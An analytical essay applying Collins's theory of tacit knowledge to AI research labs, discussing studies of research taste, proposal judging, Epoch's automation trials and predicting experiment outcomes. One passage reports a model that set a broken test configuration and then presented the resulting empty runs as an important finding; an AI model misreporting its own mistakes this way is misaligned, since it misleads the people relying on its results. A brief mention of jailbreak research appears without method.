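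Conscious attention slows typists down, but people need it to get through a tongue-twister. A machine that scanned a page and typed it out could work faster than any human, so Collins again attributes the limit to human bodies, saying it has "nothing to do with the task as a task".

### Whose knowledge becomes explicit?

Thornton objects in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that building a machine can't change what a typist knows. His example compares a professional who never looks down, a beginner who hunts for each key, and a robot. We would naturally say that the professional's knowledge of the keyboard is tacit, the beginner's is explicit, and the robot has none. But Collins counts building a machine as one way of making knowledge explicit. On his account, the professional's knowledge therefore becomes less tacit when engineers build the robot, even if she never hears about it. Thornton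 calls this "action at a distance". He thinks Collins is classifying the process of typing and has confused it with people's knowledge of that process.

Collins had already conceded a related problem in his 2011 reply to reviewers. He wanted to analyse knowledge as "stuff", apart from human experience, but he also held that only humans know anything, and he hadn't found quite the right way to reconcile the two. Henry's view in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* is closer to Thornton's. He argues that knowledge is tacit or explicit because of how it functions for the people who rely on it, whatever its content.

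Thornton and Henry are right about the typist, who can't say any more about the keyboard once the robot has been built. Collins's claim that somatic knowledge is explicable is easier to defend as a claim about tasks, meaning that someone could in principle describe or mechanize what the expert does.

Accepting the objection changes little for a forecaster. If a program could read loss curves as well as the best engineer, an outsider could use its output even if the engineer couldn't explain her judgments. But the program and the engineer would need separate track records. The program might match her on ordinary loss spikes by using different cues, but fail on an unusual one she would have judged correctly. It might also be right where she is wrong. So her skill isn't enough reason to trust the program, and a working program doesn't show that anyone has found out what she knows.

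### What is somatic in a lab?

Purely physical skill is a small part of the work at a frontier lab and mostly involves hardware. A technician may know by feel that a connector is properly in place, or by sound that a pump is about to fail. This skill matters when a run relies on thousands of chips, but it is hard to think of a forecast about AI in 2030 that would depend on it.

Trained perception lets an engineer tell from a loss curve whether a run will recover, a programmer sense a bug before finding it, and a researcher feel that a result is too good. One can reconstruct the researcher's feeling in numbers. In an invented example, one experiment in 50 produces a genuine ten-point jump in a test score, and one in 10 produces a jump of that size because the test's answers got into the training data. If nothing else causes such jumps, any given jump is five times as likely to come from a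 leak as from a genuine improvement, so the probability of a leak is about 83%.

This sum explains why the researcher's unease is sensible, but she isn't doing the sum when she feels uneasy, just as a cyclist isn't calculating v²/α. She may be reacting to something else, such as a curve that is smoother than usual. Gourlay's warning applies because someone who wrote down the sum as her method could be describing a good method that she doesn't use.

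Some of these perceptions probably began as explicit rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how a learner driver starts with rules such as changing gear at 20 miles an hour and ends up responding to whole traffic situations without thinking. Collins accepts this for driving but points out that cyclists never start with usable rules for balance. A researcher's unease about leaked answers may be more like driving. If a colleague once told her to check for leaks, that rule may still be in somebody's notes, even if she now feels only that something is wrong.

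People can also fail to notice what they are responding to because they are busy. Henry and his colleagues filmed visits to the doctor, then played the recordings back to the doctors and patients while interviewing them. Patients rarely mentioned the doctor's tone of voice, although other studies have linked it to patient satisfaction. Henry suggests that they couldn't attend to it while also talking and remembering their symptoms, which might make their knowledge of it somatic in Collins's sense. But most of what people said in the interviews was about things they had simply not noticed during the visit, which he classes as relational. A lab could try the same method by replaying the charts from a troubled run and asking the engineer at each point what she was looking at.

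### Is a research hunch somatic?

Research taste includes fast reactions and slower, more explicit reasoning. A researcher may feel excited or bored by a proposal within seconds. She may also know how the model works, what other teams have tried and which rival explanations an experiment would rule out. She can state most of this knowledge and use it to check her first reaction.

People acquire intuition from experience. They learn slowly which projects to choose, because a project may take months to turn out well or badly. A newcomer can learn faster by guessing what a mentor will say before asking, and then working out why the guess was wrong. The mentor's reasons may be explicit, but the newcomer is also learning to react as the mentor does.

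"Somatic" may be the wrong word for these fast hunches, because it suggests muscles and balance. They seem to fit better under the individual, intellectual kind of tacit knowledge that Soler and Zwart raised as a possibility.

Collins's discussion of chess gives a reason to call it somatic anyway. Dreyfus had said that no computer would beat a grandmaster, because grandmasters see patterns that nobody could turn into rules. IBM's Deep Blue then beat grandmasters by calculating a few more moves ahead than they could. Collins replies with a version of his asteroid example. If players lived long enough to spend a hundred years on each move, they would calculate too, because they would win more games that way. So if skill at chess just means the ability to win, the limits of people's brains are all that keep them from playing by calculation.

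Collins finds no reason in principle why someone could not explain or mechanize the grandmaster's own way of seeing the board. He suggests that the brain might contain something like a set of templates with complicated holes, so that two positions seem alike if they fit through the same hole. But nobody knew how to build such templates, and he compares the difficulty to making a moon rocket out of ice. Machines have since come closer to this than he expected. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It judged positions with a neural network and examined far fewer of them than conventional programs did. It may not see the board as a grandmaster does, but it showed that a machine can learn to judge positions well without anyone writing down rules for doing so.

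On balance, it makes sense to count the fast part of a research hunch as somatic. Collins classifies knowledge by what stops people from stating it, and researchers, typists and grandmasters are all stopped by being unable to observe the relevant workings of their own brains. A separate category for intellectual hunches would classify them by subject matter instead. But this reasoning applies only to hunches about what will happen, such as whether a method will work. Judging whether the result would be worth having also depends on what other researchers value, and that part of the judgement is collective.

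If this is right, a machine could in principle learn to judge which experiments will work, but that gives forecasters little idea of when it will happen. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, whereas a large training run takes months and a lab can afford only a few. Researchers can measure how well people and models already predict the results of experiments.

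### Learning the rules from what experts do

If experts can't explain their judgements, somebody else might be able to work out the rules from their decisions. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tried this with mathematics tutors. It used 700 tutoring conversations with young children, each ending in a child's mistake and paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and identify the intention behind it.

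Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. The guide they later gave to novices had eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and a three-step guide based on the conversations.

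In the first experiment, GPT-4o used the guides to reply to 122 new mistakes and then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Its replies scored an average of about 0.25 points higher with the unrestricted guide from the conversations than with the experts' framework, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

In the second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored the replies on usefulness and caring. The table shows how far below the experts' replies they scored on average.

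| Guide the novices received | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

The novices with the last guide scored slightly above the experts, though the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.6 points below to 0.8 above. They more clearly outscored the novices with the experts' framework.

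Most of that advantage was in tone. Cho and colleagues found a large difference in how caring the replies were and no clear difference in how useful they were. The unrestricted guide included an instruction to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies opened with something like "Good try". In the experts' framework, encouragement was only an option in a long list. When GPT-4o used general teaching tips from two university websites, its replies scored about as well overall as with its own guide, though they were less useful. Guides written by Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, worked worse than the experts' framework.

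The scoring is another weakness. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies as a check, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54), which matters most to a child who can't do the sum. The experiments also covered only one kind of tutoring and didn't measure whether children learned more.

Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. The results do suggest that someone other than a practitioner can usefully state things that interviews with practitioners left out. But a tutor could easily say "praise the child for trying", and the four experts may have thought it too obvious to mention. In that case the model recovered relational knowledge, which is easier to recover than a perception its owner can't describe. GPT-4o also outscored the experts by following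 its own guide, so the guide can't just describe what experts do.

A lab could run a stricter test on one of its researchers. A model would read half of her past decisions, along with the charts and code she had at the time, and write down the rules she seemed to be following. The lab would then check whether those rules predicted the other half of her decisions, and whether she could write equally good rules herself. If the model's rules worked and hers didn't, the model would have stated something she knew but couldn't say. The test wouldn't show whether her decisions were good, which the lab would need the results of the experiments to judge.

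Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, and labs keep plenty of charts, code and messages for them to read. These records contain less about what people looked at and ignored. A model might find that an engineer restarted a training run, along with the chart that prompted the restart, but no record that the engineer had also glanced at a dozen other charts and decided they were fine.

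## Collective tacit knowledge: shared standards of judgement

An engineer who reads loss curves well still has to learn how much risk her team accepts, and that standard can change without any change in her brain. Collins thinks knowledge of such standards belongs to groups. If he is right, a lab may not be able to acquire this knowledge by hiring one person, and a model can't acquire it just by reading what the group has written.

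### A salute and a greeting

Part of Collins's case is a distinction between mimeomorphic actions, such as a salute, and polimorphic actions, such as a greeting. Collins and Thorne (2026) use these examples in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. A soldier salutes by making the same movement every time, so anyone who copies the movement has saluted. A greeting has to change with the situation. Someone who gave everybody the same warm handshake, including a colleague they had greeted five minutes earlier, would soon seem to be joking, hostile, mad or foreign. A machine can take over a mimeomorphic action by reproducing the movement. Taking over a polimorphic one would require knowing which movements count as the same action in circumstances that nobody has listed.

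Making bread involves both. In the 1980s the Japanese company Matsushita developed a home bread machine after one of its staff trained with a hotel baker and noticed how he stretched and twisted the dough. Management writers took the machine as proof that engineers had captured the baker's tacit knowledge. Collins and a colleague, Rodrigo Ribeiro, disagreed. The machine reproduces the kneading, which is much the same each time, but its owner still has to judge whether the loaf is good enough. A loaf with a sunken top might be fine for toast at home but unacceptable in a hotel. Standards may also change over time, so that one generation pays extra for the dense, sour loaf that the previous one would have thrown away.

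Collins argues that the owner doesn't get to decide what the rules are, so her advantage over the machine isn't just that she has more of them in her head. His favourite comparison is with language. English speakers learn that a word has become old-fashioned or rude by talking to other speakers. Somebody who spent thirty years alone on an island might come back remembering her whole vocabulary and still get things wrong, because usage had changed while she was away. Collins therefore thinks individuals borrow this knowledge from the group and gradually lose it when they lose contact.

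Lab staff can restore a model from a checkpoint in much the same way each time. Deciding whether a result is solid enough to build the next model on depends more on the social situation, including who will rely on the result, how much harm a mistake would do and what colleagues have accepted before.

### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins spent 45 years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves. In a 2014 study, he sent a small group of them a paper arguing that the standard laser instruments couldn't detect the waves. A physics professor had written it, and one of the group remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still chose not to study it further, and Collins asked them why.

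The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and hadn't come across anything similar by him. He had little record of scientific accomplishment, and the journal and the paper relied on a small circle of people who cited each other. Something about the style seemed wrong to the physicists, and the paper seemed to be a typical attack on the theory of relativity, a kind of paper they had stopped taking seriously long ago. Collins added that a physicist's training also directs attention towards some journals and assumptions and away from others. Scientists have far too much to read, so they need some way of ignoring most of it.

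Some of these judgements aren't very tacit, although Collins and Thorne regard them as collective tacit knowledge. Anyone can look up an author's record, and a physicist who gives it as a reason has put it into words. Collins and Thorne admit that somebody could turn the complaint about citations into an index, but say it would be hard to know where to set the limit. They wonder whether their own paper, which cites Collins a great deal, would fail.

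It is harder to state how the reasons combine. When the physicist Joe Weber claimed that his detectors were orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed, other physicists gave this wild claim some attention, partly because he had earned their respect. Some of the people Collins asked also knew that they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein, so they weren't applying a simple rule against strange ideas from people they didn't know.

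The study describes how a few physicists decided, and it wasn't designed to check whether they were right. It also doesn't show how much they relied on tacit knowledge. A stricter version would hide the names of the author and journal and mix the paper with obscure but orthodox ones. If the physicists still picked it out, and an outsider given their list of reasons couldn't, the list would have left out something important.

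### Conversations that models don't hear

Collins and Thorne use the study to argue that language models learn science from the wrong end of the process, the published text. They say a new idea starts in conversation within small groups of experts who trust each other. The experts argue until most of them agree, and part of what they agreed on is published. A model trained on text learns from this settled part. When experts are still arguing over a question, the available documents are few or conflicting, and they leave out the conversations in which physicists learn whom to take seriously.

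They concede that a model might reach similar judgements from text alone, since orthodox and fringe papers differ statistically. But they think physicists would be uncomfortable relying on such statistics, which would count against every radical idea when it first appeared.

The written record contains a good deal of what a research community values. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned to judge papers from how often other scientists had cited them. Its judgements carried over to later papers, fields it hadn't trained on and other measures of a community's approval. The gains from training remained when the papers being compared were matched by topic, date and the standing of their authors and institutions, so the model wasn't simply recognising famous names.

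Proposing research that a community would choose seems to be harder. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents a research area's literature up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers the same community published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching those papers, even allowing for how little the human papers resembled one another. Collins could point out that many of the 2026 papers must have begun as conversations in 2025, which the agents never saw. But the papers also reflect who had funding, equipment and half-finished projects, so an agent could have proposed better research that matched none of them.

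A frontier lab is an awkward case for the argument because its staff hold so many of their discussions in writing. Collins and Thorne count emails and texts as part of spoken discussion once people know each other in person, and a lab has years of them, along with comments on code and plans. Anthropic's researchers also keep a model open all day and involve it in their work, which gravitational-wave physicists don't do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026.

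This could also reduce what staff learn from each other. One Anthropic employee described work before Claude as a "gift economy" of small favours, such as helping someone get a script running, which made colleagues a little more aware of each other. Claude is faster and nobody owes it a favour in return, but the employee thought each request to it was a lost chance to work with a person. If newcomers learn a team's standards through such favours, they may now learn them more slowly, or from the model.

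Collins and Thorne don't think the gap has to last. Models can already handle speech, and a model could conceivably listen to gravitational-wave physicists for years, as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics before the specialism, as Collins does. They worry more about a model that learns from everybody's conversations. Scientists control who belongs to an expert group, but a model that absorbed all talk equally would have no such control over whom it learned from.

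Collins and Thorne are less convincing when they explain why models keep improving. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a trick version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, and about a year later models were getting it right. They attribute this to people having written about the trick, or to developers having corrected the models by hand, and deny that the models reason any better. That may be true of one well-known puzzle, but it doesn't fit tasks whose answers nobody had written down. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models, but the agents had designed every experiment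 themselves. People had still chosen the problem and the way of scoring it, so the result is little evidence of whether models can judge which problems are worth solving.

### Does the group know anything its members don't?

Turner could accept nearly all of this without the word "collective". On his view, the evidence shows only that physicists talk, correct one another and end up making similar judgements. They could each reach the same verdict on a fringe paper through personal habits, formed by different teachers and different mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they share one body of knowledge. Turner also asks how a newcomer could acquire such knowledge. If nobody can state it, the newcomer has only what particular people say and do, and has to make sense of that individually.

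Collins has two main replies. The first is the argument from language. He agrees that people learn from other people, but thinks no account of a single speaker's habits can explain why a usage is correct, since the usage can become incorrect while the speaker's habits stay the same. The second is that interaction isn't enough, because a dog may spend its whole life interacting with people and never pick up the conventions of their conversation. Collins infers that humans have a special capacity to absorb the ways of a group, which a theory of interaction alone leaves out.

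The example of the dog shows that people have an ability dogs lack, but Turner can say that this ability belongs to individuals. The argument from language is stronger, but it doesn't require that groups know things. The price of wheat similarly depends on what all the buyers and sellers do. None of them sets it, and a trader who spends a year on an island will get it wrong. We can explain this without supposing that the market has knowledge beyond what the traders have.

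For someone studying AI labs, the two views have much the same implications. Both imply that a standard can change without a former employee knowing, and that a document may fail to capture it. They differ on what a model would need in order to learn the standard. If Turner is right, it would be enough for the model to see how each member of a team reacts in enough cases. Collins would expect the model to have to live in the group, but Collins and Thorne allow that a model might one day do so, which narrows the difference.

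### House standards at Epoch AI

A lab's standard may be unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down. One way to test this is to write the standard down and give it to newcomers. If they then make the same decisions as experienced staff, including in cases the document doesn't mention, the knowledge was relational. If every new kind of case needs another page, and old pages keep going out of date, Collins's description fits better. No frontier lab has published such a test, but the research group Epoch AI has run a similar one with models as the newcomers.

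Epoch tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results against written requirements based on what it would expect from an employee. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

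The graphics come closest to testing a house standard. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The model failed to infer the standard from examples, as a newcomer might. But the designer could probably have told it most of what was wrong in a sentence, so that part of the standard looks relational. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

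Some of the failures had nothing to do with house standards. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about the models, where a competent researcher at any organisation would have recognised a mistake in the set-up.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a different problem from being unable to produce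 better work, because a model that can't tell which version is better by Epoch's standards can't identify what to fix.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of public benchmarks. So something besides general ability makes a model acceptable to Epoch, and Anthropic seems to have trained more of it into its model. If ordinary training can do this without access to Epoch's meetings, much of what Epoch's staff expect must be common to good research and writing elsewhere.

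### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Epoch assumed in its test that its staff agree on what good work is. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton checked how far AI safety researchers agree about which projects are worth doing. Joren and Benton work at Anthropic, and Baig was in its fellowship programme.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals. The team discarded the poor questions and added some of their own, which left them with 45. Opus then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. The ten came from MATS, which runs a research fellowship, and Constellation, an independent research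 centre, so they didn't share one employer's standards.

Four researchers judged the proposals for each question. They first scored every proposal alone, from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard that researcher's discussion. Two researchers choosing at random would agree half the time.

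| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

At first, then, experienced researchers agreed about as often as coin flips would. Discussion didn't help overall, but it did help for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident afterwards. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something beyond combining two opinions.

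That is roughly what Collins would predict, since a conversation brought people's judgements closer to those of others who weren't part of it. But the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, and one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 that didn't involve a tie. That researcher's agreement rose by only about two points, from 59% to 62% when each figure is rounded. The biggest gains came from people who contributed between four and eight comparisons each.

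The reasons for disagreement are more informative about what kind of knowledge was missing. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work or how future AIs would behave.
- In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease of completion.
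- In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.
- In 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work.
- In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5%, it was unclear how far a proposal should answer its question.
- The remaining 19% had other causes.

About a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text or unfamiliar papers, and a sentence or two of explanation can clear those up. Experiments could sometimes settle disagreements about facts. How to weigh importance against novelty is the best candidate for a shared standard of judgement, but the researchers often weighed them differently. In one case, a researcher liked a proposal because it was the simplest first step, while her partner disliked it because it was too obvious. They understood each other but kept their original rankings.

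To build a test for models, Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest judgements. A pair of proposals qualified only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart, and no proposal could appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. For most pairs, no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so they drew a score for each from people who had judged it separately. Excluding ties, these scores agreed with the original preference 77% of the time. This figure is probably slightly too low because people use a five-point scale differently.

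The models scored between 41% and 60%. Fable 5 scored 60% with no limit on its reasoning and 48% with little reasoning. Random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from luck, especially since some pairs share proposals.

Some of the models' errors were crude. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Judges were told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

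The models and the researchers also differed in their values, or in something close to values. When models rated the proposals for importance and novelty, their choices closely followed their importance ratings. The researchers' choices were almost unrelated to the models' importance ratings but moderately correlated with their novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51). Yet Baig and colleagues had told the model that wrote the proposals that novelty has no intrinsic value. The researchers' practice may have conflicted with this written instruction, which would be a sign of tacit standards. But now that somebody has measured the difference, a lab could add a line about it to its instructions and see whether models improve.

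Baig and colleagues also ran a test with a real committee. In December 2025 they slipped two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, into the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship. Out of 74 proposals, one came 37th and the other last, and nobody noticed that a model had written either.

### Agreement and truth

Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so nobody knows which would have produced useful results. TASTE measures how well a model predicts what a group of researchers will prefer. Those preferences are a less reliable guide to the value of the research if the researchers make the same mistakes.

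Suppose each researcher picks the better of two proposals with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% would then mean that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 68% would mean 80%. (The same agreement rates would result if they were wrong that often.) But if mistakes aren't independent, agreement is very weak evidence of accuracy. Researchers who had all read the same influential essay might agree 77% of the time and be right half the time, and a model trained to match them would learn the contents of the essay.

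The problem gets worse inside a lab, where people see the same internal results, eat lunch together and learn what their managers like. Collins's theory implies that members of a group will agree with one another more than outsiders do, whatever the merits of their view. The physicists who ignored the fringe paper are in the same position, though their field has a long record of experiments against which to check its judgement.

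Agreement is enough for some purposes. If a lab wants a model to reject the proposals its research director would reject, the director's opinion is the right standard and TASTE is the right kind of test. That kind of test would also help anyone trying to forecast which projects the lab will fund. To learn whether the projects will work, one has to compare judgements with experimental results.

A version of TASTE could test whether labs have house standards. Ten researchers from one company and ten from another would judge the same proposals. If they agreed with their colleagues much more than with equally experienced people at the other company, that would be evidence of house standards. Each group could then write a page on how it judges proposals and swap pages with the other. If the pages were enough for each group to predict the other's choices, the standards could be put into words and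 just hadn't been written down.

### Detours at Anthropic

Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of research decision, and its models did better. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher tried something that sent the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

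Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

A win rate above 50% doesn't mean that the models have better judgement than the staff. Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher was known to have gone wrong, and it acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. At such moments, almost any other direction may look better. A fair comparison would also include moments at which the researcher chose well and the model could do worse. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more meaningful, since both models were compared with the same human choices.

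Unlike TASTE's judges, this judge could see what happened after the researcher's step. But nobody tried the model's step, so the judge had to imagine what it would have led to. The judge was also a Claude model. Epoch found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, and a judge with that bias would favour a step proposed by another Claude model. Newer Claude models might also become more like the judge without becoming better researchers.

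Even if one takes both results at face value, a model could be good at next steps and poor at TASTE. The right next step after a run crashes depends mostly on what caused the crash and would be the same at any company, but the value of a four-month project on supervising AI depends partly on what a community wants to know. Anthropic itself says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, though it thinks models might eventually acquire this "research taste", as they have other abilities they once lacked.

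### When people leave together

Labs often lose staff, and these departures provide a natural test of which kind of tacit knowledge a lab relies on, because Collins's kinds should differ in what a person can take along. Relational knowledge can move with one person, as it did when a Moscow physicist brought the sapphire technique to Glasgow. A skilled engineer should also keep her ability to read loss curves wherever she goes. But if a lab was good because its staff shared a sense of which results to trust and when to give up, one person who leaves should soon lose touch with that sense, while a group that leaves together might maintain it.

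In a more systematic comparison, the management researcher Boris Groysberg and colleagues followed star Wall Street analysts who changed firms. Those who moved alone did worse for years afterwards, while those who took colleagues with them showed no significant decline. Analysts who moved to a firm with better resources didn't decline either, so having colleagues along was only part of the explanation.

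Anthropic is the best-known case of a group leaving a frontier lab. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They included Dario Amodei, who had led research there; Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3; and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on scaling laws. They had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and released a version in March 2023. The company now makes some of the strongest models.

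In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a new lab and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. By August 2026, Baig and colleagues had tested the lab's Muse Spark 1.1 model on TASTE. Like every other model they tested except Fable 5, it scored no better than chance.

The two cases differ in almost every other way, so comparing them doesn't show that groups carry knowledge individuals can't. When Anthropic's founders began, few companies were training large models and much of the method had been published. Meta's recruits were trying to catch several rivals that published far less. Meta had far more money and chips, but it had an existing AI division with its own habits and managers. Anthropic has had more than five years to show results, and Meta's lab has had little more than one. Anthropic had also grown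 a great deal by the time it caught up with OpenAI, so most of the people responsible had never worked with the founders at OpenAI.

People also choose whom they leave with. Anthropic's founders shared a view about AI safety and a belief that larger models would keep improving, and they stated both explicitly. They may have succeeded because they were right about larger models. A group brings more separate skills than one person, too. If a dozen people leave together and between them know how to clean data, run clusters and design models, their new company might do well even if Turner is right that each person carries only their own knowledge.

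Some of Meta's recruits also already knew each other. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had worked together at Google DeepMind, and moved together to OpenAI in late 2024 and then to Meta. Microsoft is the opposite case, in which a group joined an established company. In 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection. Its AI division has since built a competitive model from scratch, but it also hired many other people in the meantime.

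A lab could learn more by asking each new hire, once a month, to judge a set of past decisions about which projects to fund and which results to trust, and tracking how quickly their answers came to match those of long-serving staff. If new hires matched within a week of reading the lab's guidelines and old decisions, the standards were mostly unwritten but could be learned from documents. If they needed a year, and those who worked from home took longer than those who shared an office, Collins would have a much better case. The lab could also retest people on new decisions some months after they leave. On Collins's account, their answers should drift away from their former colleagues' even if they have forgotten nothing.

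## Predicting the results of AI experiments before running them

A researcher's colleagues can all agree that an idea is good and still be wrong, so the idea has to be tried. Several teams have asked people or AI models to predict the results of experiments, then compared the predictions with what happened. These comparisons are the most direct test so far of whether practical skill in AI research comes with an ability to predict results.

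### Which of two ideas works better?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers. The ideas in each pair had the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and the same paper had tried both on at least three standard tests. The task was to read descriptions of the two ideas, without the results, and say which had won on more of the tests.

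The team gave 45 of these pairs to 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. Five researchers judged the pairs on each of five topics. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and about two thirds had published on their topic. The majority vote of the five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as random guessing.

This result makes it unlikely that NLP researchers are very good at this task, but 45 pairs is too small a sample to rule out some ability to predict. A panel with a long-run accuracy of 60% would score this badly about once in twelve tries.

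The researchers agreed with one another more than they agreed with the results. Individual votes matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the level of agreement between conference reviewers. This sounds high, but each vote also helps to make up the majority. Five coins can land in 32 ways: 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one, and 20 split three to two. The average coin therefore matches the majority

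(2 × 100% + 10 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 32 = 68.75%

of the time. A figure of 75.1% means that any two of the researchers agreed on somewhere between 55% and 63% of the pairs. That is only a little more than the 53% that Baig and colleagues found when AI safety researchers judged proposals alone.

Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate researcher on each topic, and these five people were right 60% of the time. The team calls this a ceiling because it chose them using the same answers it was scoring. If five people guessed by coin toss on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. So the 60% isn't evidence that a few people in the field are unusually good at predicting results.

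Shared mistakes would help explain why the best researchers did no better than this, since people who make the same mistakes get similar scores. Wen and colleagues found one such mistake. The researchers often chose the idea with more complicated mathematics even when it was the worse one.

A test that rewards agreement with a person's judgment can't detect mistakes like this. In *SciΠvot* (2026), for example, people and models choose between a research plan that a model wrote and the same plan after a person corrected it. People chose the corrected plan 73.4% of the time, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did so 63.5% of the time. A high score means sharing the preferences of the person who made the corrections, even where that person was wrong.

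### Learning from results without reasons

AI models can learn to outperform the researchers on these pairs. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 6,000 older pairs, telling it only which idea had won. They also gave it a tool for finding and summarising earlier papers. The model was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), seven more than the researchers' majority vote, and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge ended. An answer counted only if the model gave it again when the team swapped the order of the ideas.

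The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because the model had studied 6,000 cases with known results and they had no practice at the task. Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires plenty of practice with good feedback, and few researchers see the results of thousands of experiments in a career. Researchers might also do better on their own projects, where they know the code and remember what failed recently.

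The team then tried to teach the model to explain itself. They had GPT-4.1 write several arguments about each training pair, threw away those that reached the wrong answer, and trained the model on the rest. This didn't help. Wen and colleagues suspect that the arguments were poor, because GPT-4.1 had been close to chance before training. With only two possible answers, a worthless argument reaches the right one half the time, so the filter would have kept many worthless arguments.

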